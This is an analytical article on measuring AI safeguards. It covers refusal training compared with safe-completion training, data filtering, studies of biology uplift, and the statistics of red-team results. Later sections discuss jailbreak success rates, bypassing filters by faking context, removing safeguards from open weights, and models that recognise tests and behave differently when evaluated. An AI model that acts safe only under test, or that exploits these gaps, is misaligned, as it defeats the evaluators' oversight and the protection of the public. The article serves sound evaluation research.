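In August 2025, OpenAI published an unusually well-matched comparison of two kinds of safety training. One kind, refusal training, teaches a model to judge a request and then either comply or decline. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one version of a question but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

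Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer. During training, each answer to a safety-related request earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it doesn't help. The model therefore does best by giving as much help as is safe, or by declining and suggesting an alternative.

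Yuan and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, which differed only in the kind of safety training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, but these two models differ in many other ways, including their data and general ability. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each, and another model graded the answers.

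| Prompts | Safety, matched models | Helpfulness, matched models | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly better | Better |
| Dual-use | Better | Slightly better | 9 points better |
| Malicious | About the same | Over 1 point better on a 4-point scale | 10 points better |

The last row shows why the matched pair matters. In the matched pair, safe-completion training made little difference to safety on malicious prompts, and the model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Someone who compared only o3 and GPT-5 might credit the training with making GPT-5 safer by 10 points on malicious prompts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the method better, which could explain part of the gap, but so could any of the other differences between o3 and GPT-5.

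The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly due to the scoring. A bare refusal gets 1 out of 4 and safety advice gets at least 2, so a model that has learned to refuse curtly can't score well. The scores also leave out unsafe answers, so they cover somewhat different answers for each model. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, provide a useful check. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, they found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30 percent. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. Each model was trained only once, so the three-point difference in safety could be due to the random seed, but the difference in helpfulness probably isn't.

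The safe-completion model's unsafe answers also tended to be less severe. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted all answers, which matters because the two models fail on different prompts and comparing only their unsafe answers could mislead. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

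Both models in the matched pair had safety training, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is necessary or sufficient to prevent harmful behaviour. OpenAI would have needed a third matched model with neither kind to test that.

### Filtering the training data

Matched comparisons are even more expensive for data filtering, because researchers have to train each model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text with most documents about weapons-relevant biology removed. The strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to 8 to 9 percent of all documents. Weaker filters sent some or all of these documents to a classifier, which put back the ones it judged harmless. Every model trained on the same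 amount of text, so the filtered models trained on some documents more than once.

The researchers tested what the models had learned by asking harmless questions on related biology. Many multiple-choice questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 percent on the original test. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

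| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Filtered (four versions) | 34.0–36.8% | 24.4–26.8% | 55.5–57.9% |

Guessing would score 25 percent on the multiple-choice questions. In the first format, filtering removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, though some of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. In the second format, the filtered models scored at about chance. Filtering hardly changed the models' general knowledge.

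There was only one unfiltered run, but the four filtered runs give some idea of how much scores vary. Their scores are within 3 points of each other in each format. Even the highest is 6 points below the unfiltered model's score in one format and almost 10 below it in the other, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The protection from filtering largely disappeared when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without each question's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models but left their ability to use them. This weakness matters less if the attacker has to find the facts first, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a search tool could search without the model.

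They also tested circuit breaking, a technique applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, and combined it with filtering in a factorial design. Models with circuit breaking failed many of the questions even when given the abstract, but filtering was much harder to undo than circuit breaking. The combination gave the best overall protection, though no model withstood attackers who both altered it and supplied the information. Training the filtered models on deliberately false biology documents brought no clear benefit and often raised their scores.

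The models were small and had no chat training, and answering biology questions is very different from making a weapon. The experiment shows that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring knowledge, but not that it prevents harm. Filtering may also work only for knowledge. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests.

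### Refusal without refusal training

Models can also learn to refuse harmful requests from ordinary training text. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48 percent of these requests and the chat versions refused 90 percent. Both groups refused about 3 percent of harmless requests.

If we count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, the two-arm experiment bounds the probability of necessity (PN) between 0.47 and 0.58. This means chat training was necessary for only about half of the chat models' refusals. The estimate is rough because a program detected refusals by looking for stock phrases. The estimate also applies to all of chat training, not just refusal training.

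Newer base models may refuse because their training text includes refusals by ChatGPT and other chatbots. Developers may also filter the pretraining text or add examples of instructions, so a "base" model may already contain safeguards. But one of the three models, LLaMA 1, was trained on text collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were shorter and blunter than those of its chat version. According to a follow-up comment on the post, the older open model Pythia 12B refused 13 percent of harmful requests with a simple prompt and 100 percent when the prompt also described a polite, helpful assistant. Many of those refusals were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

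Wang, Dravid and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 with the base version of Olmo-3-7B, whose training data are public. The model refused 56.3 percent of 200 unsafe prompts and 5.5 percent of 250 safe prompts that sound similar. Of its answers to the unsafe prompts, 27.3 percent were harmful and about 16 percent were neither refusals nor harmful. The researchers also collected 1,800 documents containing typical refusal phrases from the sources of the training data. Retraining the model without such documents would show how many of its refusals come from them.

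Developers can strengthen this effect on purpose. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), attacks succeeded 44 percent of the time against an ordinary base model and 11 percent of the time against one whose pretraining was designed for safety. On a different test, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a fall from 9.9 percent to 2.9 or 1.0 percent, depending on the method. Refusal training may therefore be less necessary for models with safer pretraining, even if it works just as well on them.

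### Safety training that led to fewer refusals

Further training can also weaken refusal. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse more supportively, for instance by suggesting a helpline. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, which already refused most harmful requests, on about 7,000 examples covering suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence.

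| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the five areas (500 prompts) | 90.6% | 100% |
| Compliance with unsafe requests (SORRY-Bench, 403 prompts) | 17.1% | 0% |
| Refusals of unsafe requests (XSTest, 200 prompts) | 59.0% | 17.0% |
| Refusals of safe requests (XSTest, 250 prompts) | 13.2% | 3.6% |

The third row seems to violate monotonicity, because the training appears to have helped some attacks. The original model refused 118 of the 200 unsafe prompts and the retrained one only 34, so at least 84 prompts went from a refusal to some other answer. The drop was similar under two other sets of standing instructions, and the seed is unlikely to explain a drop this large. Barmina and colleagues think the model learned to refuse within the five areas but treated many of the other unsafe prompts as outside them.

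It is less clear whether those 84 answers would have helped an attacker, because the judge for this test checked for refusals, not harm. The retrained model often answers with a template offering sympathy and a helpline number, which the judge might not count as a refusal. The second row supports this explanation, because a different judge checked for compliance and found none. However, the two tests also use different prompts, so the model may have complied in the first test but not in the second. Grading both models' answers to the 200 prompts for harm would settle the question.

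Until someone does that, the breach of monotonicity is possible but unconfirmed. The result is still a good reason to test new safety training on harms that the training examples don't cover, because a developer who ran only the first two tests would have seen nothing wrong.

### Refusing a request and being unable to fulfil it

Refusal training usually leaves the model's ability to behave harmfully in place, so it offers the least protection for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Attackers can remove the training from their own copies, so it is not sufficient on its own against those who do, even if attacks on the original version rarely succeed. It may still stop casual users who don't bother to remove it.

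When a model is unable to answer a harmful prompt, the result can look the same as a refusal. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tested the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. It had a perfect refusal rate, but the judge rated the language of 96.2 percent of these "refusals" as low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the prompt at all. On harmless Hausa prompts, it scored only 0.26 out of 1 for helpfulness. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model seemed safe largely because it writes Hausa badly.

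The researchers then gave four versions of the model extra safety training in Hausa. All four also had a refusal rate of 100 percent, so that rate can't show whether the extra training works. Testing whether refusal training carries over to Hausa would require a model that writes the language well.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by testing the ability directly. They can give the model harmless tasks that need the same skills, as the Hausa study did, or supply information that the model may lack, as O'Brien and colleagues did. They can also send the harmful requests to a helpful-only version. If that version gives useful answers, the model has the ability, and its training is probably why the original model didn't comply. If that version fails too, the model may be unable to help, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to elicit the ability.

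## Trials of whether people gain dangerous ability from a model

A model can answer a harmful request without making anyone more dangerous, because the user might have found the same answer online or might be unable to act on it. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources alone. If a model gives no uplift on harmful tasks even without its safeguards, the safeguards aren't necessary to prevent harm.

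Red-teaming scores usually don't measure whether people gain dangerous ability from a model. If a filter blocks 1,000 detailed answers that anyone could have found in a textbook, it can have an impressive block rate without changing what people can do.

### The three-arm trial

The four-arm trial proposed earlier for a dangerous capability can test one safeguard within a set. To test the whole set, researchers need only three arms, in which people use the internet alone, the internet with the unsafeguarded model, or the internet with the safeguarded model. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed at the task with the internet alone, 30 percent with the unsafeguarded model and 12 percent with the safeguarded one.

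| Comparison | Success rates | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafeguarded model against internet only | 30% and 10% | Necessity: is there any uplift to prevent? |
| Safeguarded model against internet only | 12% and 10% | Sufficiency: does any uplift remain? |
| Unsafeguarded against safeguarded model | 30% and 12% | How much the safeguards reduce success |

Here the model gives 20 points of uplift without safeguards, and the safeguards remove 18 of those points. The safeguards are therefore necessary to prevent most of the uplift and nearly sufficient to prevent all of it.

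A trial with only the two model arms would make the safeguards look less effective. They lower the success rate from 30 to 12 percent, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) could be as low as 0.6. But a third of the people who succeed with the unsafeguarded model would have succeeded with the internet alone, and no safeguard on the model can stop them.

The internet-only arm also narrows the bounds from the two-arm experiment. If the 10 percent who can succeed with the internet alone would also succeed in either model arm, the safeguards can stop at most 20 percent of people, instead of 30. This lowers the upper bound on PS from 1 to 0.67 and the upper bound on the probability of necessity (PN) from 0.34 to 0.23, while the lower bounds stay at 0.60 and 0.20. The calculation assumes that the model never misleads someone who would have succeeded without it. That may not hold, because models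 sometimes give confident wrong answers.

### Showing that a difference is small

Researchers who compare the safeguarded model with the internet alone usually hope to find no difference. The common mistake is to conclude that the model adds nothing because a small trial found no statistically significant difference. A non-significant result means only that chance could explain the difference, and in a small trial chance could explain quite a large one. For example, Gupta and colleagues describe an early RAND study of biological attack planning that found no significant effect of model access (P = 0.64) but had only 15 teams.

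To show that a difference is small, researchers need an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference they are prepared to treat as unimportant. They choose the margin before the trial, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. For uplift, only the upper end of the interval matters, because the concern is that a model might make attackers more capable.

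Suppose a developer will accept up to 5 percentage points of uplift from its safeguarded model. In each of the following trials, 10 percent of people succeed with the internet alone and 12 percent with the model.

| People per arm | 95% interval for the uplift | Significant? | Within the 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 to 14 points | No | No |
| 1,000 | −0.7 to 4.7 points | No | Yes |
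| 2,000 | 0.1 to 3.9 points | Yes | Yes |

Statistical significance alone doesn't show whether a model's effect is tolerable. The smallest trial finds no significant difference, which could falsely reassure a developer, because the model might still more than double the success rate. The largest trial finds a significant difference, but one that is tolerable by the developer's own standard.

Showing that a model provides little or no uplift requires a large trial. If the model adds nothing and 10 percent of people succeed without it, the developer needs about 565 people per arm for an 80 percent chance of confirming that the uplift is below 5 percentage points.

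The choice of margin is partly a judgement about risk. A margin of five percentage points may be acceptable for a minor fraud but far too large for a weapon that could start an epidemic. The existing success rate also matters. An increase from 40 to 45 percent is modest, but one from 1 to 6 percent means six times as many successful attackers.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience did real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other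 76 internet access alone.

The tasks used low-risk materials. Three of them together stood in for the work of building a virus, and the researchers preregistered completing all three as the main outcome.

The trial met most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Participants worked on supplied computers, which blocked language models in the internet-only arm. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which arm each came from. The main analysis included the 25 of 153 participants who left early or missed too many sessions. Four people in the internet-only arm admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

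Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The P value was high (0.759), partly because the researchers tested only whether the models helped, and the group with models did slightly worse.

The estimated uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The trial therefore makes an uplift of 10 points unlikely, but it wouldn't be enough for a developer whose margin is 5 points. At the upper end of the interval, models would double the success rate, from 6.6 to about 13.5 percent.

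The interval is wide because few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for the public, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

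The trial is, however, evidence against uplift as large as many experts had expected. Before the results were out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecasts were 12 percent success without models and 27 percent with them, an uplift of 15 points, which is well above the top of the interval. Of the three groups, the virologists overestimated success the most.

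#### Progress short of completion

Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, this gap was statistically significant (P = 0.025). That result is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, because attendance may have depended on which group people were in, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

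Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people with models than without reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people pass from one step to the next and an early lead carries forward. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent that AI access helped, depending on the task.

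After seeing the results, the researchers also designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the trial can't confirm it.

#### Which safeguards were off

Hong and colleagues state that the safety classifiers, which filter what goes into and comes out of the models, were off. They don't mention removing refusal training, which would have required special versions of the models. Parry and colleagues say only that some relevant models had their biosecurity safeguards removed. The participants probably used models that could still refuse, so the trial compares the internet alone with unfiltered models, not with fully unsafeguarded ones.

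This may have made little difference, because the tasks resembled ordinary laboratory work, which the models had little reason to refuse. But if refusals hindered participants, the trial understates the uplift from a model with no safeguards.

#### What the result means for necessity

The trial found no clear uplift for a filter to prevent among these novices on these tasks. If the true uplift was at the top of the interval, and a filter would have removed all of it without affecting anyone else, about 93 of every 100 people would fail with the filter on. The filter would have been necessary for about 7 of those failures, which gives a PN of roughly 0.07.

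A PN that low could still justify a filter if many people might try, or if a single success could kill thousands.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

A second study from February 2026 found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. The longest took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

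This figure appears to be a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is still a large effect.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take 90 minutes or more, so this comparison probably favours the novices.

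#### How participants were assigned

The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants with a technical background, each to a single condition. The other ten alternated between working with and without models from one task to the next.

The result rests heavily on those ten people, who supplied most of the data because they worked through about 200 questions while the others typically did a single task. Alternating has the advantage of comparing each person with themselves, but someone can learn from a model in one task and use that knowledge without it in the next, which would make the uplift look too small. Participants also picked their next task from a shared list, so if they knew which condition came next, they could have saved easier tasks for one condition. The researchers limited this by telling them to work on whichever set had the fewest completed tasks. Neither the learning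 between tasks nor the choice of tasks is likely to explain an effect of this size.

#### Whether the safeguards got in the way

According to the study's summary, 89.6 percent of participants with models reported little difficulty obtaining relevant information despite safeguards, but the researchers didn't ask about safeguards. After each task, they asked participants for general notes, including any times when a model was unhelpful or frustrating. A language model then marked the notes that mentioned trouble with refusals or safety filters. The 89.6 percent are the cases with no such mark, so they include everyone who didn't mention safeguards at all.

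The percentages in the same results all fit a total of 77, which is more than the number of people in the study, so each case is probably one person's work on one set of tasks, with some people counted several times. The marking also seems unreliable. A separate label for refusals by a language model appears in 24.7 percent of cases with models and 22.1 percent of cases without, although people in the second group had no model that could refuse them.

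Better survey questions would still give only weak evidence about sufficiency. Novices often can't tell a correct answer from a vague or wrong one, so a safeguard could withhold the important part without their noticing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer may deter people more than a refusal, because they don't realise they should look elsewhere. Participants may also have met few obstacles because developers want models to answer most of these questions, which are useful to students and researchers as well as to attackers.

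The accuracy results are more informative about sufficiency than the notes are. If the models had their usual safeguards on and novices still did far better with the models than without them, those safeguards were not sufficient to remove the uplift on these tasks. Whether the safeguards should have removed it depends on how dangerous the help was.

Safeguards may have affected the results on one set of tasks, a long virology problem. Participants scored 53 percent on it with models and 58 percent without, and it was the only set where models didn't help. When the researchers gave the same problem directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. Another explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that everyone received a research paper containing much of what they needed. Participants could also switch to a model that didn't refuse. A trial arm with safeguards off would have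 helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Why both results can be right

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Laboratory work | Questions and coding on a computer |
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Assignment | Random | Random for 47, alternating for 10 |
| Safeguards | Filters off, refusal training probably on | On |
| Result with models | 5.2% completed the core tasks | About 17% accuracy |
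| Result without models | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |

The difference is most likely due to the kind of task. A model can often answer a written question by itself, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In a laboratory, someone still has to handle the equipment and notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows people what to do with their hands.

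The outcomes also differ in strictness, since completing three difficult tasks in a row is much harder than getting a better average score. On individual steps, where the Active Site trial could measure partial progress, the results of the two studies are at least in the same direction.

Skill in using models may matter too. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had tested language models before. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to groups, but 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture to one. The models also often suggested the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, which a novice would struggle to notice. However, people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so practice alone may not have helped.

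The study with filters off found less uplift than the one with safeguards on. Differences in safeguards can't explain this gap, because safeguards should reduce uplift. Someone who treated the two studies as arms of a single trial would conclude that safeguards make models more helpful to attackers.

Neither study can show what effect a safeguard has, because each compares internet access alone with access to models in a single safeguard setting. The Active Site trial had no arm with the filters on, and the other study had no arm with safeguards off.

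### Two studies from July 2026

The trial by Gupta and colleagues tested an Amazon model before its release. The trial's three groups differed in whether and when people received the model, so it did not compare safeguards. The results show why researchers should measure uplift as well as answer quality. By one measure, the instructions in some model-assisted plans were as good as an expert teacher's in all four areas tested (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological area. In the other three, a red-teamer who graded only the instructions might have overstated the need for safeguards.

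*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* uses test questions instead of people and distinguishes requests that the model's provider refused from those that an added filter caught. It measures how much more often a system intervenes on risky biology questions than on similar harmless ones. In the two set-ups that met the study's main criteria, the provider's refusals alone produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points. Adding a filter left the gap unchanged in one set-up and reduced it by 4.3 points in the other. Someone who saw only the final results might have attributed the gap to the filters.

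The filters might have caught the same requests if the provider had let them through, as with other layers that act in sequence. To find out, researchers would need to test the filters with the provider's refusals turned off. They would then need a trial with people to learn whether the blocked answers would have given anyone a dangerous ability.

### Cost, speed and realism

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The researcher considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since developing a leading set of biology test questions can cost as much as the trial did. Much of the cost is fixed, so it is fairly easy to let the same participants use an extra model. A separate arm for a safeguarded model would cost more, because it needs its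 own participants.

Trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model.

This schedule depends on the company being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model on the company's own servers gives too much uplift, the company can strengthen the model's safeguards, but it can't do so for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

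Future trials may need to be much larger. After seeing the Active Site results, forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with models to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. If 6.6 percent still succeeded with the internet alone, researchers would need about 650 people per arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting even the difference forecast for 2030.

A trial can also underestimate the uplift that real attackers would get, because participants may learn to use a model well only after the trial ends, and other people may build tools that make the model more useful. Active Site's trial could have overestimated uplift because it provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into a single project. It tested only whether novices could do laboratory work. A model might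 give more help to a team of experts doing original research, but experts are harder to recruit and success at such research is harder to define.

METR's last lesson is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Filters take months to develop, so a company that waits for proof of uplift may have to delay a dangerous model or release it without them. Using filters before they are necessary also gives the company time to find weaknesses and make them block fewer legitimate requests.

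## What a clean test says about a deployed system

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so developers more often rely on a clean test, in which attackers try to get harmful help from the protected model and all fail. The safeguards stay on throughout, so the test can't show whether they are necessary. It can provide evidence that they are sufficient, but how much depends on the attackers, the number of independent attempts and how closely the test resembles the deployed service.

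### What a single success can refute

One successful attack refutes a developer's claim that a filter stops every attack of some kind, but no number of failed attacks can prove the claim, because the next one might succeed. The success should be reproducible, since a single harmful answer may be a grading error. Kaur gives a rule for how much a reproduced success should count. If the procedure would wrongly report a success 2 percent of the time, a reported success multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harmful output by about 50 (1/0.02), so someone who began with even odds would then be about 98 percent sure.

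Some tests refute sufficiency without statistics. In July, CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, reported a pilot of Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. When testers asked models to help malicious actors prepare terrorist activity, almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help. The models' safeguards were clearly not sufficient to block those requests, although the benchmark grades only the answers and doesn't show what anyone could do with them.

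For some policies, a perfect guard is mathematically impossible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a model that can produce any finite text and a guard that checks its output. It proves that the guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. A ban on printing a particular password meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files does not, because no algorithm can determine this for every program. Blocking all programs would enforce the second ban, but it would also block harmless ones.

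Other safeguards fail because attackers can imitate legitimate users. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) argues that a safeguard can't be reliable if it depends on context that an attacker can copy. For example, a filter that allows questions about toxins from anyone who claims to be a doctor will also allow them from an attacker who makes the same claim. If no tester makes this claim, the test will come out clean.

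### The rule of three

A clean test does put a limit on how often attacks succeed. If each attack has a probability *p* of success, the probability that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent. Any higher rate would produce a clean test less than one time in twenty. Solving for *p* gives approximately

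upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attacks, all failed | Upper 95% limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The second and third rows are the sizes of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful prompts, and of the largest of eight test sets that Kaur reviewed. Kaur suggests that developers publish these limits instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful answers. The limit is often less reassuring than the clean result. At a success rate of 0.57 percent, 100,000 attacks a year would result in 570 successes.

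### Small rates and repeated attempts

Even a small success rate *p* adds up if attackers can keep trying. Over *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives current rates for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, the chance of getting past the safeguards within one attempt was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The formula gives the following chances for repeated attempts:

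| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. At the other extreme, 1.4 percent of attacks might always work and the rest never. Someone who kept repeating one randomly chosen attack would then have a 1.4 percent chance of success even after 50 attempts. Attackers who repeat themselves probably fall between the two extremes, while those who learn from each failure could succeed more often than the table shows. A developer can estimate the real success rate by giving each tester 50 attempts and counting how many testers succeed.

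### How much a clean test should change our minds

The rule of three shows which success rates a clean test makes unlikely. Kaur asks how well the test can distinguish an unsafe system from an acceptable one. Suppose the unsafe system gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one to 1 in 2,000. With 520 independent prompts, the unsafe system has a 59 percent chance of a clean result (0.999⁵²⁰) and the acceptable one a 77 percent chance (0.9995⁵²⁰). Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

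((1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005))⁵²⁰ = 0.77

A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence. To update a belief, we multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by the ratio. Someone who began by thinking there was a 50 percent chance that the system was unsafe would now put it at 44 percent.

The evidence would still be weak if the acceptable level were set lower than half the rate. Even if the alternative were a system that never gave a harmful answer, the ratio would be 0.59.

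Kaur calculates how many prompts it would take for a clean result to reduce the odds by a given factor, again comparing each rate with half of it:

| Unsafe harm rate | Odds halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

How much a clean result must reduce the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, a clean result must cut the odds a hundredfold to justify release. Existing test sets can achieve this for harms that occur once in 100 prompts but not for much rarer ones. Even with 100,000 prompts, the practical maximum, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unsafe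 rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

The same calculation shows that a single harmful answer is sometimes reassuring. If the harm rate were 1 in 100, we would expect about five harmful answers to 520 prompts. Getting only one therefore favours a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by about 7 to 1, and getting none favours it by about 14 to 1. When the rates compared are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one harmful answer favours the higher rate, but only by 1.5 to 1. A single successful attack disproves a claim that a safeguard is perfect, but it may give little evidence of how often attacks succeed.

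#### Better tests instead of bigger ones

Each trial provides much more evidence if the test usually breaks unsafe systems and rarely breaks acceptable ones. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would break 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and someone who began with even odds would now put the chance that the system is unsafe at 10 percent. It would take about 4,400 of the earlier prompts to get as much evidence.

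Even if a campaign breaks most unsafe systems, its failure is weak evidence that a system is acceptable if it breaks acceptable systems almost as often. A campaign that breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 85 percent of acceptable ones fails against 10 percent and 15 percent of them respectively, which gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Five such failures in a row provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If the two rates were equal, failure would provide no evidence.

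Kaur invented these rates to illustrate the calculation, and real ones are difficult to measure. Developers can estimate the first rate by having the same red team attack systems with known weaknesses. Estimating the second requires systems known to be acceptable, which are harder to find, but developers can cautiously assume a deliberately high value, which makes the test look less informative.

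### When the trials are not independent

These calculations assume that trials are independent, so the upper limit comes out too low when prompts are correlated. If 520 prompts were 52 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and all rewordings of an idea had the same outcome, the limit would be 26 percent instead of 0.57 percent. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found that none reported how strongly results were correlated. Only one result in the nine documents included the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials.

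A more serious kind of dependence arises if the model can tell it is being tested. If it then refuses everything, the 520 refusals all follow from one decision, and another 10,000 prompts would add almost no evidence. Kaur notes that this also undermines the estimate of how often a red team breaks unsafe systems. A campaign may succeed against a reference model that doesn't recognise tests and fail against an equally dangerous model that does.

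Even independent trials support conclusions only about the kind of prompts in the test. Suppose a filter works in English but fails in Welsh, and the test is entirely in English. The true harm rate on the test prompts could be zero while every attack in Welsh succeeds. To apply the test's limit to a deployed service, the developer needs a reason to think that real attacks resemble the test prompts, and adding more English prompts doesn't provide one.

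### Adversaries who wait

Some adversaries have good reason to behave differently after a test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) studies robots and AI agents whose inputs an outsider can tamper with. The outsider does nothing until an evaluator certifies the system, then attacks. Singh compares this to devices in some vehicles that complied with the rules during tests but not on the road.

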